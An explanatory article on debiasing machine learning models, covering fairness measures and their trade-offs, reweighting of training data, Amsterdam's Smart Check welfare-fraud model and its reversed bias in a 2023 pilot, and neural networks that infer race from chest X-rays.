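# Debiasing machine learning models by reweighting, constraints and human review, and why subtle bias often survives

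## What debiasing tries to change, and what makes a bias subtle

Debiasing means changing a machine learning model, its training data or how people use its outputs so that the model stops treating groups of people differently without good reason. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. It can learn which applicants tend to repay from old loan files, or which words tend to follow which from a large body of text. Those examples come from people's decisions about whom to hire, whom to search and what to write, so a model that copies their patterns accurately also copies the unfair ones.

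There is a large body of research on debiasing. For *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) screened 672 papers from seven conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and kept 100 that proposed a way to reduce bias.

### Bias, protected attributes and proxies

A model is biased, in the sense used here, if it systematically treats people or topics differently in ways the task does not justify. A model that misreads one file in fifty from every group is inaccurate but not biased, because its error rate is the same for each group. A breast cancer model that flags more women than men is not biased for that reason alone, because the disease is more common in women. Whether the task justifies a difference is a matter of judgement and cannot be settled by a formula.

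A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or nationality, on which decisions should not depend. Deleting it from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, can leave bias in place because other data may be correlated with it. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south; in group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. Past loan officers favoured the north, so a model trained on their decisions without the group column learns to approve only northern applicants. It approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

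The address in this example is a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Deleting the address as well doesn't solve the problem, because other features can also be proxies. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States were slightly correlated with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues. If the average of a bell-shaped feature differs between men and women by a fifth of a standard deviation, which would hardly show on a chart, guessing gender from it is right 54% of the time. With a hundred such independent features, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with four hundred, 98%. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* points out that developers cannot list every combination in advance.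 Many proxies also carry information that the task needs. Occupation, for example, is correlated with both gender and income, and a lender has good reason to ask about income.

Deleting the column can still help. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) examines logistic regression, a common model that adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. If group membership is among the features, every member of the worse-off group can lose the same fixed amount from the total, however strong the rest of their application. Small changes in the total move the probability most near 50%, which is often the cutoff between yes and no. The deduction can therefore make the gap in decisions wider than the gap in outcomes in the data. On several datasets, models without the column were almost as accurate and selected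 the groups more evenly. This is a good argument for deletion as a first step, although deletion does not address the lender's northern rule.

### Selection rates and error rates

To say how far a model favours one group, researchers use fairness measures, numbers that compare groups. Most of them come from a confusion matrix, a table that sets a model's decisions against the truth. Here is one for 100 applicants from group A to a training course, where a model offers places to the people it predicts will finish:

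| | Would finish | Would not finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Turned away | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The base rate is the share of the group that would finish, here 50%. The selection rate is the share of the group that gets a place, 50 of 100, or 50%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-finishers who get a place, 10 of the 50 non-finishers, or 20%. The false discovery rate is the share of places that go to non-finishers, 10 of the 50 places, also 20%. Its complement, the positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of places that go to finishers, here 80%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of finishers who get a place, 40 of the 50 finishers, also 80%.

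Another 100 applicants come from group B, and only 20 of them would finish. The model offers places to 16 finishers and 4 others, and turns away 4 finishers and 76 others. Group B's selection rate is therefore 20%. Its impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 20% over 50%, or 0.4. US employment guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that this four-fifths rule has become a convention across fairness research. The rule's official standing is less secure, because a proposal to rescind the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's decades-old guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

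The measures require different data. A selection rate can be computed from the decisions alone, while a false discovery rate also requires the later record of the people selected. False positive and true positive rates also depend on what would have happened to the people turned away, and an employer seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Hiring audits therefore rely heavily on selection rates, which can miss unequal treatment. *Classification* describes a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen hires then perform worse, so the company's own selection process gives their group a bad record.

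Any fault in the recorded outcomes also distorts the error rates. Models that predict reoffending are usually trained on later arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

### Why the measures conflict

In the course example the model has the same PPV in both groups (0.8) and the same TPR (0.8). Its false positive rates differ all the same: 10 of 50 in group A and 4 of 80 in group B, or 0.20 and 0.05. Nobody built that gap into the model. It follows from counting, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the count into one line. With p for the base rate, it reads:

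FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of n people, the model correctly picks TPR × p × n of them. For each correct pick it makes (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or one for every four correct picks at a PPV of 0.8. The false positive rate is the number of wrong picks divided by the (1−p) × n people who should not have been picked, so n cancels. This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, a difference in base rates therefore produces a difference in false positive rates.

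Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both claims were correct. Among the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the data, from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates and equal PPV and TPR, the identity implies a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate was also higher, which widened the gap. A false positive in court can lead to a longer sentence, whereas in the training course example it gives someone a free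 place.

If a model making yes-or-no decisions produces some false positives and the groups' base rates differ, then PPV, FPR and TPR cannot all be equal across the groups. (Missing people is not enough to cause this conflict, because a model with no false positives has an FPR of zero in every group.) Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores. They required that scores be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out positive, and that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, as do people who turn out negative. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. This is true however the scores are produced, so the result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

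Under the theorem, one fairness measure can still improve without another getting worse. If better data raise PPV and TPR from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups of course applicants, the false positive rates fall to 0.10 and 0.025, and the gap between them halves from 15 to 7.5 percentage points. Every other error rate improves too.

Exact equality is also more than most practitioners want. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) laid a grid over the possible rates and counted the combinations that the identity permits. When the measures had to match exactly, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When groups could differ by up to ten points, there were 199,314. A tolerance of five points still allowed many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. Their trials on real data had mixed results. For one outcome on a Ukrainian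 language exam, with base rates of about 4% for girls and 11% for boys, they found no selection of any size that met the limits. In the successful trials, the search used the true outcomes to choose people. It showed that a selection meeting all the limits exists, which is much easier than training a model to find one.

Somebody still has to choose which fairness measure to put first, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases that choice on how the model is used. In a detention decision, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have committed an offence, so the case for putting equal false positive rates first is strongest. If a positive result leads only to a further check, missed cases may matter more. A doctor who applies one risk-score threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores above all.

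### Where the remedies act

Reweighting acts on the data by giving training examples different weights, so that errors on heavily weighted examples count more during training. Developers may set the weights to make group and label statistically independent, so that knowing a person's group doesn't help predict the recorded outcome in the weighted data. They may instead set them so that each group counts equally, regardless of how many examples it has. Amsterdam used weights of this kind, calculated by a simple formula, in a model for detecting welfare fraud. Reweighting doesn't change the features, including proxies, and it can balance only recorded groups.

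A fairness constraint requires the model to meet a limit on a fairness measure, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Developers can build the limit into training, as the hiring-assessment company pymetrics did, or apply it when they choose between finished models or edit one. They can often do this with little loss of accuracy, because models with similar accuracy can treat groups quite differently. Models that do well on the same test can also make different decisions. Höltgen and Oliver give a toy case with four equally common types of applicant, whose true chances of success are 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. Of three perfectly calibrated models, one accepts a single type, another accepts two, and the third accepts all four. A constraint's weakness is that it covers only the measure and the groups that the developers wrote into it.

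Human review acts mainly on the output, which a person checks and can reject or change. People can also step in earlier by checking the data from which the model learns. Some laws require human oversight of important decisions. The argument for human review is that a person can weigh circumstances that the data doesn't record. Hashky and Ragan accept that argument but warn that people who correct a model's bias may add their own. Even perfectly fair reviewers would be limited, because they usually read one case at a time.

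### Subtle bias and distributed bias

A subtle bias is too small or too plausible to notice in any single output, and can be seen only by comparing many outputs. For example, a hiring model might accept 50% of male applicants and 45% of equally qualified women, with a plausible reason for each rejection, such as a gap in the CV or a stronger applicant. At the men's rate, about five more of every hundred women would have been accepted, but a reviewer couldn't tell which five from their individual files.

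The cause of a distributed bias is hard to find because many features, parameters or examples carry the bias jointly, and none of them reveals it alone. Suppose a hiring score adds up the hundred weak features again, and the men's average on each is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. In the total, the gap is two standard deviations, and with a cut-off midway between the groups the model accepts 84% of the men and 16% of the women. Anyone who looked at the results would see the disparity, but an engineer looking for its cause would find that every feature looks harmless and that deleting any one of them shrinks the gap only from 2.00 standard deviations to 1.99. *Classification* has a more natural example, a model that predicts income from DNA by way of ancestry. The traces of ancestry run through the whole genome, so removing a few markers leaves most of those traces in place.

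Either property can occur without the other. The bias in the hundred-feature score is distributed but obvious. A model that deducts a small fixed amount from the scores of women's college graduates might be subtle in its outputs, but an engineer who inspected it would find the whole bias in a single number. A bias that is both small and spread out is hard to find in either the model's results or its parts.

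Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. Each criterion compares some average between the groups. If the groups' data differ at all, the difference can lie entirely in comparisons that the checklist omits, even when base rates are equal. The theorem counts any difference between the groups as a possible violation, including differences that no one would object to, so it limits what can be certified more than it predicts harm. Adding well-chosen criteria does reduce the worst case. Removing all group information from the data doesn't solve the problem either, because Smola and Smola showed that when base rates differ, features that hide the group completely, both overall and among people with the same outcome, carry no predictive information.

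### How many decisions reveal a five-point gap

The size of sample that would expose the 50% and 45% hiring model is a standard calculation. It starts from two risks. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. A power of 80% means catching a real gap of this size four times in five. On the normal curve these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.842. The average of the two selection rates is 0.475, and the number of people needed in each group is:

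n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55))² / 0.05²

This comes to about 1,570 people per group, or more than 3,100 decisions in total. Because the gap is squared in the formula, halving it to 2.5 points raises the requirement to about 6,300 per group.

If a model accepts 50% of men and 45% of women, a reviewer who reads 40 files from each group is unlikely to notice the gap. The reviewer should expect to see 20 men and 18 women accepted, and chance alone typically moves that difference by four or five. Reading each file more carefully would not help, because the evidence is in the comparison between files. The four-fifths rule also misses the gap, since the impact ratio is 0.9 and the rule's threshold is 0.8. Yet if 100,000 women apply, 5,000 fewer are accepted than would be at the men's rate.

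The paired test needs far fewer cases. The tester gives the model two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the name at the top of a CV, and compares the outputs. Because each CV is compared with itself, the large differences between applicants don't add noise. Suppose changing a man's name to a woman's turns an acceptance into a rejection in 5% of pairs and never does the reverse. About 160 pairs then give the same 80% chance of detecting the bias. If 10% of pairs flip against the woman and 5% flip in her favour, the net gap is still five points, but the test needs about 470 pairs. The tester also needs no record of who would have done the job well, and a difference in base rates can't explain the result, because both inputs describe the same qualifications.

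Paired tests can contradict the group measures. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The result appeared to reach parity on the traditional measures, but data from an audit study, in which researchers compare the treatment of matched applicants, still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%. However, a paired test measures only the effect of the sign that the tester changes. Swapping the name on a CV leaves the postcode, college and hobbies unchanged, so any bias that those carry together affects both versions equally.

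## Reweighting training data: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out the standard way to calculate weights that make group and label independent. They reasoned that if a model is trained on data weighted this way, its predictions will depend less on group. Deleting the protected attribute had proved unreliable. On US census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year selected men at a rate 16.5 percentage points higher than women with the sex column and 16.7 points higher without it. On a Dutch census, deleting the sex column reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

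### How the weights work

Each case gets a weight that depends on its group s and its label y:

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

Each case's weight is the share of cases that would have its group and label if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually do. Suppose 1,000 past welfare investigations covered 400 non-Western applicants and 600 Western ones, and caseworkers labelled 240 in each group suspicious. Non-Western applicants make up 40% of the cases, and 48% of all cases are labelled suspicious, so independence would give 0.4 × 0.48 × 1,000 = 192 non-Western cases labelled suspicious. There are 240, so each gets a weight of 192/240, or 0.8.

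| | Actual cases | Cases if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, suspicious | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Non-Western, not suspicious | 160 | 208 | 1.30 |
| Western, suspicious | 240 | 288 | 1.20 |
| Western, not suspicious | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |

In the weighted data 192 of 400 non-Western cases and 288 of 600 Western cases are suspicious, which is 48% in both groups.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, worked out how this affects a logistic regression that includes group as a feature. The weights shift every score in a group by the same amount on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no), in the direction from the group's own base rate to the overall rate. In the example, a non-Western applicant's risk score drops from 56% to 44%, while a Western applicant's rises from 56% to 64%. The smaller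 group moves further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

Amsterdam's model did not have nationality among its features, so reweighting the training data could affect its scores only through proxies. Suppose the model sees a single feature, whether an applicant has had several addresses. 300 of the 400 non-Western applicants and 150 of the 600 Western ones have, and within each group this is unrelated to being suspicious. In the unweighted data, the suspicious share is 53% among people with several addresses and 44% among the rest, because most people with several addresses are non-Western. In the weighted data both shares are 48%, so the model no longer treats several addresses as a sign of risk. The correction also changes scores it was not meant to change, lowering those of the 150 Western applicants with several addresses and raising those of the 100 non-Western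 applicants without them.

### Smart Check

Amsterdam started designing its model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to show that it could do better.

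In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send a doubtful one to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city meant Smart Check to take over the first sorting, so that it would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. The model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of algorithms, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

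Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details of Smart Check. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the contributions, so staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 features included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

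Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. This creates a risk of label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled non-Dutch applicants suspicious more often than Dutch ones, the model would have learned from those labels as if they were correct.

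### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse compared the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
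| False positive rate: share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, which meant a higher false discovery rate. In *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the city describes a "Fairness tree" for choosing a suitable measure. For Smart Check, it chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. They thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

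The false positive share has the practical advantage that it can be computed from the size of each group and the outcomes of the flagged cases, without investigating the applicants whom the model did not flag. Its drawback is that equal shares can still leave applicants with nothing to investigate more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were recorded as investigation-worthy. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one, because such applicants made up a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group.

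### What reweighting corrected before the pilot

The city tested the model outside its training data, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

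The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they replace a manual process. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The two results may be connected. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the outcomes would have learned to score Dutch applicants as lower risk. Checking this would require case-level data, which the city could not release.

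The city then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality, following the pattern of Kamiran and Calders's formula. It gave less weight to suspicious non-Western cases and unsuspicious Western ones, and more to the other two combinations. As intended, the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city wrote in the register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

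The bias against men remained, because the city had not tried to correct it and the weights could not do so directly. The weights depend only on nationality and label, so non-Western men and women with the same label get the same weight. Suppose that half of the 400 non-Western applicants in the earlier example are men, and that caseworkers labelled 140 of the men and 100 of the women suspicious. Reweighting lowers the suspicious share from 70% to 59% for men and from 50% to 38% for women, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 21.

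The first model already had a higher false positive rate for full-time parents than for people without children, and reweighting widened the difference. Lighthouse found this in its own analysis. A spokesperson for the city said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Such a side effect can arise, as in the address example, because weights that change what the model learns from a feature also change the score of everyone with that feature.

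The gap in false discovery rates also grew. Flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often, and reweighting made the model flag more of the weaker cases among them. Lighthouse overstates the problem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, because a better model can improve several measures at once even when base rates differ. But reweighting adds no information about the applicants, so it was unlikely to improve the model in that way.

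Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about such effects in a letter before the pilot. He wrote that even if reweighting removed the overall bias against migrants, the model might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

### The pilot and the reversal

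From June to August 2023 (Lighthouse's dates; the register lists April to July), the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, this time with real consequences. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was meant to reduce, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding cases that deserved investigation.

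Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the whole project ended in the fall of 2024.

### Why the bias may have reversed

The model flagged too many people for investigation because its threshold was far too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but the share among ordinary applicants was much lower. If that share was 7% and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly split data would mean only about a 9% chance that an application was investigation-worthy. Lighthouse points out that the city could easily have raised the threshold. Doing so would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, but it would not necessarily have made the groups equal.

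The difference between investigated cases and ordinary applicants could also have distorted the comparison between groups. The weights cancel the association between nationality and label in the training data. If that association was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the weights would have overcorrected and given Dutch applicants scores that were too high, which fits the direction of the nationality result. This is less convincing as a full explanation, because the 2021 and 2022 applications also came from ordinary applicants. Something would have to have changed between then and the summer of 2023.

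Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighting could overcorrect even in simulations where the labels were accurate by design. They generated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions and trained six kinds of model on them. In one condition, the smaller group made up a fifth of the population and had a true prevalence of 13.5%, against 10% in the larger group. With a decision tree, the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases was 0.3 percentage points before reweighting and 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterwards. With logistic regression, reweighting narrowed the gap, but about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the smaller group, where the rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed these effects.

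In those simulations a positive prediction leads to care, so the group whose scores fall is worse off. In Amsterdam it led to an investigation, so the group whose scores rose was worse off. Whether that was unfair depends on whether the labels were accurate, but the formula gives the same weights either way. If caseworkers had exaggerated the risk of non-Western applicants, lowering those scores corrected a mistake. If the recorded difference was real, the weights shifted flags towards Western applicants without justification.

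Subjective labels could have affected the pilot's results as well, because a flag counts as wrong when an employee decides that the case did not deserve investigation. If employees were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals, those groups would seem to have more wrongful flags under any sorting method. They did have more under both the caseworkers and the pilot. But employees also judged the first model's flags, and that model wrongly flagged men and migrants more often, which counts against this explanation.

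The difference between women and men could plausibly be due to chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, which is within the range of the first model's results. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, or about 146 women against 120 men. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values compatible with such a result, would run from 0.98 to 1.52, which just includes a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the interval would be wider, from 0.92 to 1.61. The gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth of all applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 18.3%, the city would have needed about 2,000 applicants of each sex, more than twice as many as the pilot had.

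The swing from bias against men to bias against women is somewhat stronger evidence than the pilot gap alone. If the earlier test was as large as the pilot and had similar error rates, chance would produce a swing this large about one time in 25. But the 14% bias against men was in the model before reweighting, so the weights may have caused part of the change. Lighthouse also divided the applicants in eight ways, and an occasional large swing is likely with so many comparisons. For nationality, it describes the share of wrongful flags among Dutch applicants as "substantially higher". If the groups were equal in size and had the same 15% rate, a ratio above about 1.25 would exceed ordinary noise.

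The earlier success is also open to doubt. In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) tested reweighting and two other methods in nine experiments, each with 100 different splits into training and test data. The results varied so much that a method could improve fairness on one split and worsen it on another. Uncertainty about fairness was usually about ten times as large as uncertainty about accuracy, and it grew as the protected group got smaller. Partial debiasing gave fairer results than full debiasing in 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method. The test put reweighting at a disadvantage, because its weights aim to equalize selection rates and the researchers measured error rates. Amsterdam's use had the same mismatch, since the city wanted equal shares of wrongful flags.

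Overcorrection and chance together seem the most plausible explanation for the nationality result. The sex difference is small enough to be due to chance alone, although it could also be a side effect of the weights. A pilot of this size also could not have shown that the model was fair. Even if it had measured no difference between women and men, the true ratio could, under the same assumptions, have been anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.25.

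### Whether the city should have built it

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" claim that the model was not discriminating. He did not consider this a reason to abandon it and wanted about 12 more months of testing and refinement. Groot Wassink judged that he could not defend a system with such a bias before the council. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

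The critics had objections that more testing could not resolve. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart doubted that the city could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what people would do next. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

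The proportionality argument is strong against a model that increases investigations, as this one did. It would be weaker against one that achieved the original aim of investigating fewer people, because caseworkers already make biased choices about applicants. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. De Zwart's objection to judging people by data about others would apply even to an accurate model with equal error rates.

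Outsiders can check only part of this history. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse sent it code and received totals for each group. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain. The totals cover only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show how the model treated migrant women, the group in de Zwart's warning.

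Amsterdam has gone back to having caseworkers sort the applications. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

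## Balancing data for neural networks: chest X-rays that reveal race

Amsterdam's officials could list the 15 features in their model, but a neural network that reads X-rays has no such list. It converts each image into hundreds of numbers, called internal features, and calculates a diagnosis from them. Training determines what these numbers represent, which can include patterns that nobody asked for or noticed. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and scans, which radiologists generally regard as impossible.

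They measured recognition by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. On chest X-rays from three US sources, the AUC for recognizing Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks trained on one source and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98, so they were not relying on the practices of a single hospital. The AUC was 0.96 for chest CT scans, 0.92 for neck X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

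### The search for the signal

The researchers tried to find out what the networks were responding to by testing whether simple facts about the patients could predict race without the image, and then by removing or degrading parts of the image.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
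| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with no disease | 0.94 |
| Chest X-ray without its brightest pixels, mostly bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Average brightness of the tissue | 0.50 |
| Chest X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred chest X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

Body mass, breast density and disease labels predicted race little better than guessing. Networks could also identify race among patients of similar body mass, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 for a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group. Disease may therefore provide part of the signal, although balancing the mix usually means discarding images, and a smaller training set also makes a network less accurate.

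The signal was spread across the image. The researchers divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and found that removing any one square made little difference, while a single square was usually almost as good as the whole image. Covering the areas that seemed to contribute most to the network's predictions left an AUC of at least 0.67. A filter that keeps only fine detail made the images so faint that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays, but the network still recognised race. Recognition was still slightly better than chance when X-rays were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

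If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the group averages, and an AUC of 0.97 to a gap of 2.66. Reaching the larger gap would take about 220 independent clues as weak as body mass. The grid test suggests that the clues are also repeated across the image, because one-ninth of it is nearly enough to recognize race. Any bias that draws on this signal would therefore be distributed, and deleting one suspicious region or feature would hardly reduce it.

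Some medical images reveal race less readily than chest X-rays do. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks given heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well but race much less accurately. The race predictions transferred poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

### Fairer errors at the original hospital

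A network that can be trained to recognise race might still diagnose everyone equally well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined networks trained only to diagnose. They froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from its internal features. The classifier's performance measured how strongly the network encoded the attribute.

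They then compared how strongly each network encoded an attribute with how much its underdiagnosis rate differed between groups. This rate is the share of ill patients that a disease-detecting network misses, or that a network labeling X-rays "No Finding" calls healthy. The gaps between groups were as large as 30 percentage points for age, and networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "No Finding" task, 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung.

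In total, the team trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives. Three kinds of remedy matter here:

- Resampling shows the network examples from small groups more often, which on average has the same effect as giving them larger weights.
- Worst-group training keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest error.
- Adversarial removal trains a second network to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal features, while the first learns to diagnose disease and make those guesses fail.

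These remedies worked at the Boston hospital. With ordinary training, the rate at which networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Resampling reduced gaps in some settings, and worst-group training and adversarial removal could close this gap with little change in the overall AUC. But as the gaps in underdiagnosis shrank, the "No Finding" scores became less equally calibrated across groups, as one would expect from the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. Fairer networks also did worse on two common measures of how reliable their positive results are and how many cases they catch.

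### Different results at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, including some in Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but the same was not true of fairness. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. The fairest network on the developer's data could therefore be one of the less fair ones at a hospital that bought it.

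A network can become unfair at a new hospital because its errors increase more for one group than another. One network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Balancing errors on one hospital's patients does not prevent this.

The team also looked for a way to choose a network when only the original hospital's data are available. Across 42 combinations of new site, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller gaps at the new site than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial removal was the best of the training methods. The reported significance levels are too extreme to come from 42 cases and seem to reflect the 1,000 random resamples of those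 cases, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. Still, it makes sense that a network with less information about the group would depend less on how group and disease happen to be related at one hospital.

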